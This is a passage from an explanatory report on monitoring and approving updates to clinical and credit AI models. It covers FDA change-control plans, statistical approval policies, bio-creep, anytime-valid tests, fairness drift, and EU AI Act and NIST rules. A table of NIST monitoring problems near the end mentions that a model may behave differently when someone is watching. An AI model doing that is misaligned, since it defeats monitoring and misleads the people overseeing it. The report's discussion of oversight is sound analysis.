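Allowing a lighter review in return for later monitoring also assumes that someone will do the monitoring. Hospitals are unlikely to do it evenly, since independent hospitals check their models much less often than those in larger systems. Makers have the technical skill but may not see what happened to the patient. Adrienne Lenz, a regulatory specialist at a law firm, points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that the FDA has previously offered to accept data from after launch in place of some earlier evidence,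 but has been reluctant to do so in practice. She adds that the new monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. Without them, a maker could get a lighter review and then do little of the monitoring it promised.

Abulibdeh and colleagues, by contrast, want the FDA to require makers of all moderate- and high-risk AI devices to register prospective trials before clearance, according to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* (2026). This would produce better evidence at launch but delay useful devices.

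Comments on the discussion paper closed on October 19. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, health care providers and companies submitted hundreds of comments. Formal guidance may be years away, since the FDA took more than five years to go from its first paper on AI devices that change to final guidance on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs).

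On November 18, ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said that the nonprofit, which works on medical device safety, had an FDA contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI wants to measure how devices perform over time and is looking for hospitals to take part. ECRI's existing network for reporting device problems now also accepts reports about AI, and has begun to receive them. Schabacker gave no timetable or budget and named no hospitals.

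## Testing one update after another

A device maker with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) can release one update after another, as long as each passes its test. The model can still get much worse this way. Suppose a hospital accepts any new version of its sepsis model whose AUROC is at most 0.01 below the previous version's. Ten updates that each lower the AUROC by 0.01 would all pass, but together they would take it from 0.80 to 0.70. Statisticians call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials in which a new drug can pass even if it is slightly worse than the latest approved one.

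### Six policies for approving updates

*Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2021) compares six policies for automatically approving a stream of updates. At each step the maker proposes a new version, the policy accepts or rejects it, and new patients with known outcomes arrive. The policies test a version only on patients who arrive after the maker proposes it, so the maker can't have trained it on them.

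An update is acceptable if sensitivity and specificity each fall by no more than 5 points and at least one of them rises. This lets a maker trade a little specificity for more sensitivity, or the reverse, but a series of acceptable updates can lower both. If one update lowers specificity by 2.5 points and raises sensitivity by 1.25, and the next lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25, both measures end up 1.25 points lower.

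| Policy | Approves a new version if it is | Limit on errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Never approves | No updates, so no bad ones |
| Blind | Always approves | None |
| Reset | Acceptable compared with the latest approved version | 5% for each test, none for the series |
| Baseline | Acceptable compared with the original | 5% for each test, none for the series |
| BAC | Acceptable compared with every version approved so far | Number of bad approvals |
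| BABR | Acceptable compared with every version approved so far | Bad approvals relative to proven improvements |

BAC stands for "bad approval count." An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier. The policy gives each test an error rate α and keeps the total within a budget:

sum of α over the tests in the last 15 steps ≤ 0.2

On average, the policy makes no more than 0.2 bad approvals in any 15 steps. Each test uses part of the budget, which becomes available again once the test falls outside the time window. Without the window, the budget would run out and the policy would approve hardly anything.

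BABR, short for "bad approval and benchmark ratios," is more generous to a maker whose updates work:

expected bad approvals / (1 + expected benchmarks) ≤ 0.2

A benchmark is an approved version judged better than the previous benchmark under the policy. Feng and colleagues count benchmarks rather than approvals because a maker could otherwise gain more room for error by alternating between two nearly equal versions. The policy also limits the share of false benchmarks.

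### No policy won every simulation

The preprint of the study, *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), gives average results from 50 runs of each scenario. These are the figures for sensitivity:

| Policy | Proposals slowly get worse (final version) | Proposals improve, then alternately worsen and improve (final version) | Model retrains on a growing dataset (average over the run) |
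|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Blind | Not reported | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

In the first scenario, Reset had lost about 7 points each of sensitivity and specificity by the time it had approved about ten models. Baseline prevented this because it always compared proposals with the original. But in the second scenario the original was poor, so Baseline approved about 43 models, including many that were worse than versions it already had. The PCCP's impact assessment has the same weakness because it also compares each version with the original, which doesn't protect later improvements.

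The third scenario favors the reckless policy. The first version had learned from only 20 patients, and nearly every update helped. BAC and BABR lost about 10 points of average sensitivity by waiting for proof. The right amount of caution depends on how good the maker's updates will be, which a regulator doesn't know in advance.

The error limits also assume a stable population. When Feng and colleagues simulated versions whose ranking kept changing over time, BAC finished with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for a model that was never updated. Averaged over the whole run, the difference was only about 2 points. They suggest continuing to score old versions to check that their ranking is stable. They also exclude software whose predictions change the outcome, which rules out any effective sepsis alarm.

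In *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, Feng (2020) tried to handle changing populations. The method learns from incoming results how readily to approve updates, and the model can decline to predict, which incurs a fixed penalty. If the population changes only gradually, the model's average loss never exceeds that penalty plus a small margin. This guarantee is useful when a doctor can easily take over, but much less useful for a sepsis alarm, because declining to predict leaves the patient without a warning.

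### False alarms from monthly tests

A hospital also has to check the version in use. If it runs a test at the 5% level every month and nothing is wrong, the chance of at least one false alarm in two years is 1 − 0.95^24, or 71%. Testing five groups separately each month makes 120 tests, and the chance rises above 99% if the tests are independent.

The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which leaves about 0.04% for each. But a group with 40 sepsis cases a year has only three or four a month. If the model normally catches 80% of cases, it would miss all four cases in a month 0.16% of the time by chance. Because 0.16% is above the 0.04% threshold, the corrected test would not raise an alarm even if the model missed all four.

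Correcting in this way does even more damage if the hospital releases every update unless a test finds harm, because adding groups makes harm harder to find. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated an update that harmed one group slightly more than the limit allowed. A rule that released updates unless a test detected harm accepted this one in 93% of trials with one group and 99.7% with 32. A rule that required proof in every group that the loss was within the limit accepted it in less than 3% of trials. The second rule needs no correction for the number of groups, because a harmful update would have to pass in the group it harms.

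That harm was barely over the limit, so no test could have been expected to find it. In a second, more worrying example by Zhang and colleagues, an update lowers a group's performance by 20 points when the limit is 5. The estimate has a standard error of 10 points, which is realistic for about 40 cases. The hospital would release the update 56% of the time if it blocked only updates proven harmful, and less than 0.1% of the time if it required proof of safety.

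### A test that is valid at every look

Sequential tests avoid the problem of repeated looks by keeping a running score. Suppose the hospital wants to know whether the model's sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 70%. The score starts at 1, and the hospital multiplies it after each patient with sepsis:

Case caught: new score = old score × 0.70/0.80 = old score × 0.875

Case missed: new score = old score × 0.30/0.20 = old score × 1.5

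The hospital raises an alarm if the score reaches 1/0.05, or 20. Each factor is the probability of that result at 70% sensitivity divided by its probability at 80%. If the true sensitivity is 80%, the average factor is 0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, by Ville's inequality. The hospital can therefore check the score after every patient for as long as it likes. Statisticians call such a test always valid or anytime-valid.

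The drawback of the running score is slower detection. A single test on a date fixed in advance needs about 110 cases for an 80% chance of detecting the fall to 70%, while the running score needs about 160. A whole hospital with 500 cases a year would therefore wait about four months instead of less than three, and a group with 40 cases a year would wait four years instead of less than three.

The score works best for the size of drop the hospital designed it to detect. If sensitivity falls only to 75%, an alarm takes about 2,600 cases on average. The hospital can average several scores designed for different drops, though this slows detection somewhat. A long period of good performance also pushes the score far below 1, so a later drop takes longer to detect. A cumulative-sum chart prevents this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The chart will eventually give a false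 alarm, so the hospital sets the threshold according to how many false alarms it can tolerate.

Newer methods adapt the idea to harder questions:

- *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) monitors credit models by taking each month's number of defaults as given and testing whether the expected borrowers are the ones defaulting. A recession that raises everyone's risk doesn't set it off. It would therefore hardly react to the scorecard whose default rates doubled in every band, and the bank would need a separate check on the total.
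- *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) tests whether a model performs well in every subgroup above a minimum size. An alarm means that at least one group does badly, but the method doesn't have to identify the worst one.
- *On the Tightness and Computational Tractability of Higher-Dimensional Confidence Sequences* (2026) compares an old and a new model on overall and subgroup accuracy together, with margins of error that remain valid at every look.

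None of these methods creates more cases. Slow declines remain difficult too, and Dolin and colleagues list them among the open problems in monitoring.

### Choosing and judging on the same patients

Suppose a developer tries 20 updates on a test set with 100 sepsis cases, and each update has a true sensitivity of 80%. The standard error of each measured sensitivity is 4 percentage points. If the updates' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 87% on average, by luck alone. Real updates to the same model make many of the same errors, so the effect is smaller but still present.

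A significance test doesn't help if the developer uses the same data to choose the winning update. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that all did slightly more harm than the rule allowed. Testing each at the 5% level and releasing any that passed led to a harmful release in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% among the candidates cut this to 3%.

*BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) measured how often updates only appear to improve a model, using real and synthetic datasets. Among updates that looked better than the old model on the validation data, between 12.5% and 25.6% were no better, or were worse, on data kept aside. These false improvements made up 38% to 64% of the updates with an apparent gain of half a point or less, compared with at most 4% of those with an apparent gain above two points.

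Sunaryono's remedy splits the labelled data into three parts. It chooses an update using two parts and tests it on the third, repeating this until each part has been used for testing. It accepts the update only if the low end of the estimated gain is above a set minimum. In the four main sets of experiments, at most 1.7% of accepted updates were false improvements. In the 12 clinical tasks, the rate fell from 20% to zero, but the tasks came from only six sources, and all the tests used past data. Each decision also used up to 1,800 labelled cases, far more than a small group provides.

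Reusing one test set for months creates a further problem, because each result can influence the developer's next proposal. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022; four of the six authors worked at the FDA) limits the feedback to whether each update passed. Even then, the developer can choose the next update based on the results so far, so T updates create 2^T − 1 possible tests. A year of monthly updates has 4,095, and a simple correction would allow each an error rate of only 0.0012%. The paper's method instead passes an approved update's error allowance on to later tests and accounts for how similar successive versions are. In the paper's experiments, it kept errors under control and approved substantially more good updates than earlier methods.

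The safest course is to keep the final test data away from the developer altogether. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance on PCCPs calls for this.

### Ten years of surgery on US veterans

All these rules depend on which measure the tester is protecting. An update that passes on overall performance can still change the performance gap between groups. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* defines fairness drift as performance changing differently across groups, and leaves open whether it should ever be a reason to pause a tool.

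Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, looked for fairness drift in 1.74 million operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. They used records from 2013 to build three models, which predicted death, pneumonia or an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days of surgery. They then checked each model every quarter from 2014 to 2023, comparing Black with white patients and women with men. The models didn't use race as an input.

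The researchers ran two copies of each model and left one unchanged. Software monitored the other copy's calibration across all patients and recalibrated the model when its calibration got worse. Over the ten years, the software recalibrated the death model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

| Gap | Without updating | With updating |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission, accuracy by race | Stable | Stable |
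| Pneumonia, accuracy by race | Widened | Widened |
| Readmission, accuracy by sex | Widened | Stayed close to its original size |
| Death, accuracy by sex | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia, accuracy by sex | Widened | Widened about as much |
| Pneumonia, calibration by sex | Narrowed | Stable, and wider than without updating in later years |

The pneumonia model's accuracy fell for both Black and white patients, but faster for Black patients. Updating improved it for both groups without closing the gap. Without updates, the calibration gap between men and women narrowed because predictions for men got worse while those for women held steady. Updating kept that gap open, so a hospital that cared only about its size would have preferred the model without updates. The gap stayed open because men made up 91% of the patients, and an update aimed at the whole population mostly improved the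 predictions for men.

Accuracy alone can be a misleading measure of these models. Only about 1% of patients died, so the death model's accuracy depends almost entirely on how many survivors it wrongly flags. At the start, the pneumonia model was 9 points more accurate for women than for men, but its sensitivity was 18 points lower for women. Women got pneumonia less often, and the single threshold flagged fewer of them.

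Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory. They didn't correct for the number of comparisons, though they used a 1% significance level instead of the usual 5%. The updates adjusted the models' probabilities without retraining the models from scratch, so the study can't show how full retraining would affect the gaps. It does show that a hospital can't assume an update affects every group the same way, because the same kind of update narrowed one gap, left others unchanged and kept one open.

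Even this national dataset was too small for some questions. It includes about 3,700 operations on women per quarter after 2013, fewer than 40 of which led to a death. The margin of error on sensitivity in a single quarter would be about 13 points. The plausible range for the initial 18-point gap in sensitivity for pneumonia was 1 to 34 points. The researchers didn't compare other racial groups because the numbers were too small.

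### How fast a model can change and still be checked

With the usual 95% margin, measuring a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 points needs 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05², or about 246 cases. How long that takes depends on how many patients share the same version:

| Patients | Sepsis cases a year | Time to reach 246 |
|---|---|---|
| A group making up 8% of one hospital's patients | 40 | 6 years |
| Everyone at one hospital | 500 | 6 months |
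| The same group at 74 such hospitals | 2,960 | 1 month |

A model that changes every month would go through 74 versions in those six years, with three or four of the group's cases for each. The hospital would replace every version long before it could measure how well that version worked for the group. The shortest interval between updates that allows a full check is the time needed to collect the cases plus the wait for their outcomes. For a lender predicting default within twelve months, that interval is at least a year, however many customers the lender has.

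Pooling data from several hospitals is the most effective way to shorten the interval, but the hospitals all have to run the same version of the model. Hospitals that have retrained Epic's second sepsis model on their own patients run different versions. A good average could also hide poor performance at one hospital.

Evidence about earlier versions helps in testing an update, because two successive versions usually agree about most patients and only the disagreements affect the comparison. If both versions are tested on the same patients and disagree on 5% of a group's sepsis cases, measuring the difference in sensitivity to within 5 points takes about 77 cases, or two years of data. Testing them on separate patients would take nearly 500 cases. The hospital can run both versions on past patients, provided it didn't train either one on them. But comparing each update only with the last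 version allows bio-creep, in which small losses accumulate over successive updates. Comparing with a frozen original prevents performance from falling below that version's, but the two will disagree more as the model changes, so each comparison will need more cases.

Even a paired comparison can fail for lack of data. Zhang and colleagues tried their rule on small models that read handwritten digits, with 35 to 37 test cases for each digit and a permitted loss of 3 points. The rule rejected the update in all five runs, and again in all five runs of a second experiment, where the updated model was slightly more accurate overall. At the 5% level, the paper's general formula would have required an update to beat the old model by about 38 points on every digit. No update could have passed, because the old model was about 95% accurate. A less cautious test would need fewer cases but rely on stronger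 assumptions.

The running score can also continue across updates, in which case it tests the claim that *every* version so far has caught at least 80% of cases. The 5% limit on false alarms still holds. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) pursues a similar aim for AI systems that judge one study after another while their own methods change. For the hospital, an alarm would mean that some version fell short, though perhaps not the current one. A single bad month would easily go unnoticed, because three missed cases in a row multiply the score by only 3.4.

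A hospital could also limit the share of patients whose alerts change with each update. It can count these changes without waiting for outcomes, but the limit would have to be very tight. Only 5% of patients develop sepsis, so changing the alerts of 1% of all patients could change sensitivity by as much as 20 points. A limit of 0.1% would keep the change within 2 points, but twelve such updates in a year could still add up to 24 points. The hospital therefore also has to limit the total change since the last full check.

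The remaining option is to update less often. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts carry out a thorough review every couple of years, with an automatic policy approving updates in between. Waiting does a lot of harm when a new model is still learning quickly, as in their third scenario, but much less once the model has levelled off and its patients are changing slowly. Even with yearly updates, one hospital would see only 40 cases from the group per version. Seven hospitals running the same version for a year would collect enough cases, but only by the time the version was due for replacement. Collecting enough by halfway through the year would take 13 hospitals.

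## What the EU AI Act and NIST ask for after deployment

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require companies that supply high-risk AI systems to monitor them for as long as they are in use. It also lets a system keep learning without a new assessment if its maker planned and assessed the changes in advance. Unlike the US guidance for banks, the Act is binding, but it sets no minimum accuracy, sample size or schedule. In July 2026 lawmakers postponed its main requirements to December 2027 or later, partly because technical standards weren't ready. NIST's framework in the US addresses similar topics and is voluntary.

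### Which systems are high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law already requires an outside body to assess. This covers many medical devices, probably including a sepsis alarm. A system can also be high-risk because its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, such as education, employment and law enforcement. The listed purposes include screening job applicants and assessing a person's creditworthiness.

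A company can decide that its Annex III system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank analysis, notes that national authorities can overrule such a decision. This exemption doesn't cover credit scoring, because an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk.

Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it. A hospital that buys an alarm is a deployer, while a bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both.

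### The provider's monitoring

Article 72 is the Act's main rule on monitoring (European Commission online edition). It requires providers to "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data can come from deployers or other sources, and must let the provider judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy. Where relevant, the provider must also study how the system interacts with other AI systems. The provider sets all this out in a monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation.

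This duty is stronger than the US rules for medical devices, which rely heavily on reports of individual malfunctions. A provider that waits for complaints isn't complying. But the effort only has to be proportionate to the technology and its risks, and the provider largely decides what good performance means. Under Article 15, it has to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and declare in the instructions for use what that level is and how it was measured. A lender could declare only an AUROC, and its monitoring would then miss a doubling of defaults at every risk level.

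Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in Article 15. They conclude that its robustness requirement means systems must be resilient against disruptions to performance. That reading would arguably cover drift, but it does not settle how large a fall in performance is too large.

### The deployer's duties

Under Article 26, deployers have to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and make sure any input data they control are relevant and representative. They also have to monitor the system as the instructions describe. If they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they have to suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

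Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That is long enough to check a sepsis alarm against patient outcomes, but too short to check a prediction that a borrower will default within a year. Unless another law required longer retention, a lender could delete January's logs in July, six months before it learned how many of that month's borrowers had defaulted.

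The Act eases both sets of duties somewhat for banks. A bank that supplies a credit model can build the monitoring plan into the systems it already runs under EU financial law, and a bank that uses one meets its monitoring duty by following that law's internal governance rules. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but those rules weren't written to detect a gap between two groups of borrowers.

When one organisation sells a system and another uses it, getting the results back to the provider is hard. For example, a hospital knows which of its patients developed sepsis, but the vendor of its sepsis model doesn't. The EU AI Act requires deployers to inform providers "where relevant," but doesn't specify which outcomes they should share or how often. A vendor that wants to meet its own monitoring duty would have to specify both in its contracts.

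### Serious incidents

Providers must report serious incidents to the national authority of the country where the incident happened. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, defines these incidents to cover harm that a system causes directly or indirectly. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The table gives the deadline for each case, and Blue Note Logic's *Reporting of serious incidents* explains the two-day and 15-day limits.

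| Incident | Days after the company becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 |
| Death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 |
| Breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 |

The last row has no counterpart in the FDA's reporting system. A credit model that unlawfully discriminates against an ethnic group can be a serious incident even if nobody was injured and the software ran as designed. Companies that already report incidents under equivalent EU laws have to report only incidents of this kind under the AI Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73*.

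It is much less clear when a company becomes aware of such a breach. Suppose a bank finds that its model approves 34% of applicants from one ethnic group and 40% of all other applicants. The difference is unlawful only if the bank can't justify it, and lawyers could spend months on that question. The bank might argue that the 15-day reporting period starts when the lawyers finish. A bank that never compares the groups has nothing to report, so the reporting duty depends on how well the monitoring plan covers comparisons between groups.

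The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) presents reporting as an early warning system that would let authorities notice "potentially harmful patterns." The Commission was due to issue the guidance by August 2025 but published only a draft for comment that September. In November 2025, the Commission still listed the guidance as under preparation.

### Feedback loops

For systems that continue to learn, the European Commission's *Article 15* requires developers to remove or minimise the risk that possibly biased outputs will affect the data the system takes in later. Developers must also address any such feedback loop with suitable measures.

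A self-updating credit model seems to fit this description, because it never finds out that some of the applicants it rejected would have repaid. The Act doesn't specify a remedy, but a bank could cite this rule to justify the cost of approving a few randomly chosen applicants whom the model would reject.

The wording fits a retrained hospital alarm less well. When treatment succeeds, retraining on the outcomes can make the alarm rate high-risk patients as safe. This is a feedback loop, but the original output was accurate rather than biased. A provider could therefore argue that the rule doesn't apply, although the retrained alarm would still have to be accurate enough to comply with the rest of the article.

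### Changes planned in advance

Before a high-risk system goes on sale or into use, it needs a conformity assessment, the process of showing that it meets the Act's requirements. A later "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

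The European Commission's *Article 43* makes an exception for systems that continue to learn, under which changes to the system "and its performance" don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the explanatory text that accompanies the law, adds that the conformity assessment must have covered these changes. It describes learning as a system "automatically adapting how functions are carried out."

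A model that a team refits by hand every month may not match that description. Even so, the refits aren't substantial modifications under the general definition if they were planned in the initial assessment.

The idea resembles the change control plans (PCCPs) that the US FDA reviews before authorising a medical device. But for credit scoring and most other Annex III purposes, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, with no outside body involved, so it both sets the limits and decides whether they are strict enough. A national authority can ask for the documents later, and bodies that enforce discrimination law can obtain them through that authority.

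CERRE notes that providers have a strategic choice about how broadly to define the initial assessment. A broad assessment lets them make more changes without repeating it. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that supported or contributed to the series of papers that includes this analysis, and such companies would benefit from a generous reading of the rules. Even so, CERRE concludes that changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, since anything beyond them could create new risks.

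### A credit model retrained every week

Suppose a bank makes about 460 loans a week and expects roughly 25 of them to default within a year. Every Sunday, software retrains the bank's credit model on the latest loans with twelve months of results. The bank's plan fixes the model's inputs and sets three limits. AUROC must stay above 0.64, predicted defaults must be within 10% of actual defaults on loans kept out of training, and women's approval rate must be at least 90% of men's. The software discards any version that fails one of these limits.

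| What happens | Probable result under the Act |
|---|---|
| A new version passes all three limits | Planned change, so no new assessment |
| A version approves women at 87% of men's rate, and the software discards it | The system in use hasn't changed |
| The bank releases that version anyway | Outside the plan, so a new assessment if it affects compliance |
| The bank adds data from customers' current accounts | Outside the plan, so a new assessment if it affects compliance |
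| The bank uses the score to price life insurance | New purpose, so a new assessment |

The exception exists for the case in the first row. Without the exception, the bank might need 52 assessments a year. But the result is only as reliable as the tests behind the three limits.

The approval ratio is easy to check, because the bank can run recent applications through each new version before releasing it. The limit on defaults is harder to check. The bank's loans produce about 1,280 defaults a year. If the bank keeps a fifth of its loans out of training, it has about 257 defaults to test on, and the margin of error on the ratio of actual to predicted defaults is about 12%. So the test can't reliably show that a version is within the 10% limit. The bank would need to keep out nearly 30% of its loans just to reduce the margin to 10%.

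Testing a version on the loans it approved is even harder. Each version handles one week's loans, which produce about 25 defaults, so the margin of error is nearly 40%. Reducing that to 10% would take the combined loans of about 15 versions, and the results would arrive a year after the last of those versions was replaced. The bank can show that its procedure works on average, but not that any particular version does.

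The plan prevents bio-creep by setting a fixed minimum AUROC rather than a permitted fall from the previous week's version. A fixed minimum also fits the recital better, since a bank can hardly claim to have assessed changes that have no end point.

CERRE treats routine retraining as a grey area. Its example is a hiring tool that an employer retrains on the latest twelve months of applications, which may slightly change the tool's performance across demographic groups. CERRE wants the Commission to publish criteria for when a change affects compliance, along with lists of changes that do and don't. The Commission is preparing guidelines on substantial modification, and Spain's AI agency, AESIA, covers the subject in a section of its *Conformity assessment guideline*.

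A third party that substantially modifies a system becomes its provider. If a hospital retrains a vendor's alarm on its own patients' data in a way the vendor didn't foresee in its assessment, the hospital could therefore take on all the provider's duties, which many hospitals would struggle to meet.

Planned changes can also affect systems that nobody modified. CERRE describes a hospital where one model estimates patients' risk before surgery and another, on the ward, uses that estimate to set its alarm's sensitivity. Suppose an update to the first model, within its plan, moves 50 patients from high to low risk, and 10 of them later deteriorate. If the ward alarm catches 90% of such cases at its sensitive setting and 70% at its normal one, it will now miss three instead of one. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification. The duty to study interactions with other systems matters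 here, but the vendor of the first model may not know that the second one exists.

### Using sensitive data to look for bias

Comparing groups requires knowing who belongs to each. EU data protection law gives special protection to data on ethnicity, health, religion and some other characteristics, but not to data on sex or age. Estimating ethnicity from names and addresses, as Upstart's monitor did, probably wouldn't avoid these rules, because the estimate is itself information about someone's ethnicity.

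The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act and added Article 4a, which allows the use of such data to detect and correct bias. The original Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. Deployers, and providers of other AI systems, now have it too, but the new article doesn't oblige them to use it. The use must be strictly necessary, and six conditions apply:

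- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't do the job.
- The organisation limits re-use and applies up-to-date security and privacy protection.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
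- Its records explain why it needed the data.

These protections are sensible for a single check before release but harder to reconcile with continuous monitoring. A bank that corrects a gap in March and deletes the data can't check whether April's version has brought the gap back unless it collects the data again. A hospital that needs several years to collect enough cases from a small group would have to justify keeping sensitive data for that long.

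The ban on sharing causes more trouble, because pooling cases from several hospitals is the most practical way to measure an alarm's performance for a small group. Under Article 4a, the hospitals can't send their patients' ethnicity to one another or to the vendor. They could probably share totals instead. If each hospital reports only that the alarm caught, say, 32 of 40 cases in a group, the vendor can add up the figures without seeing anyone's record, though very small totals might still identify people.

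There is also some doubt about what a provider may do after release, because its permission refers to the Act's rules on checking training, validation and test data for bias. A provider that retrains its model weekly always has new training data, so it is clearly covered. A provider that only wants to monitor the results of a locked model has a weaker case.

### The new dates

Regulation 2026/1744 took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

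| | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for Annex III systems, such as credit scoring and hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Template for the monitoring plan | Binding rules by 2 February 2026 | Guidance by 2 September 2027 |

The amendment postponed the rules on classifying systems, the technical requirements, and the duties of providers and deployers, but not Articles 72 and 73. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the date that article took effect. The monitoring and reporting duties therefore already apply, but they seem to have little to apply to, because the rules that make a system high-risk and the requirements that monitoring is supposed to check aren't yet in force.

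The Commission originally had to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans, but now it has to publish guidance with an optional one. The European Parliament and Council said the change would let providers fit monitoring to their own organisations. That is reasonable, since a lender and a hospital need different plans. But a binding template could have required every provider to include some facts, such as the number of outcomes in each group and the date of each version, and a regulator will find it harder to compare plans without them. The guidance is due only three months before the first companies have to comply.

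A high-risk system that reaches the market before its compliance date falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. It's unclear whether weekly retraining counts as a significant change. A recital in the original Act equates a significant change with a substantial modification, but the test for substantial modification depends on what was planned in the initial conformity assessment, which older systems never had. If regulators decide that retraining leaves the design unchanged, a credit model launched in November 2027 could be retrained for years without any assessment.

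### For and against the delay

The European Parliament and Council gave two main reasons for waiting: the technical standards were late, and so were many of the national authorities that would enforce the rules. A company that follows an official harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. Without standards, each company must work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means, and may have to redo the work later. In July 2026, lawmakers still described the standards as delayed and told the Commission to ask for more of them to help companies that must follow both the AI Act and product safety law.

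Liberties, a European civil liberties group, opposed postponement before the Commission proposed it. The group wrote in *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025) that calls to "stop the clock" should "be rejected out of hand" and that the EU should enforce the existing rules on reporting incidents.

The argument about standards is more convincing for some duties than for others. A provider might reasonably want a standard before choosing a measure of robustness, but it doesn't need one to record its model's scores, note when each version went live and compare the predictions with what happened. The delay also postpones evidence, since a lender that starts monitoring on the new date won't have twelve months of results on the first loans it monitors until December 2028. It also gives companies 16 more months to launch systems that may then stay outside the Act.

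The Commission had wanted to tie the start date to the standards being ready, according to CERRE, but lawmakers chose fixed dates. This removes the risk of indefinite delay, but companies will have to comply without the standards if they are late again.

### NIST's voluntary framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and applies to any organisation and any kind of AI. It groups its advice under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Two of these functions deal directly with systems in use.

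*Measure* covers how an organisation tests and tracks risk. The organisation should monitor how the system and its components behave in production, evaluate fairness and document the results. People who didn't build the system should take part in regular assessments, and users and affected communities should be able to report problems and appeal decisions. The organisation should also record the risks it can't measure, which is especially useful for small groups. A hospital with only 40 cases from such a group would have to write down that it doesn't know whether its alarm works for them.

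*Manage* covers what the organisation does with the results. The organisation should have a monitoring plan that includes handling incidents, managing changes, and overriding and eventually retiring the system. Someone should be clearly responsible for switching the system off if its performance doesn't match its intended use. The organisation should also monitor any pre-trained models it builds on, and tell affected people about incidents and errors.

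The NIST framework sets no numerical limits and no special test for systems that learn continually. A bank could follow every item and retrain its model weekly with as many or as few checks as it chose. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The plan did not call for changes to the advice on monitoring.

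### What practitioners told NIST

NIST's March 2026 report on monitoring, AI 800-4, is separate from the framework. Rao and colleagues held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 experts from federal agencies, one with 26 from universities, companies and civil society, and one with 157 members of NIST's AI Consortium. These add up to 216, but the report gives a total of more than 250, about 200 of them from outside government. The researchers also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted the comments and excerpts into six categories of monitoring and listed the problems in each.

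| Category | What it measures | Examples of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Reliable outcomes to check against are late or missing; no agreed baselines |
| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently | Logs lie scattered across many computers |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Little research on how they influence each other |
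| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | A model may behave differently when someone is watching |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | The rules are complicated and keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Incident reports can miss harm spread thinly over thousands of people |

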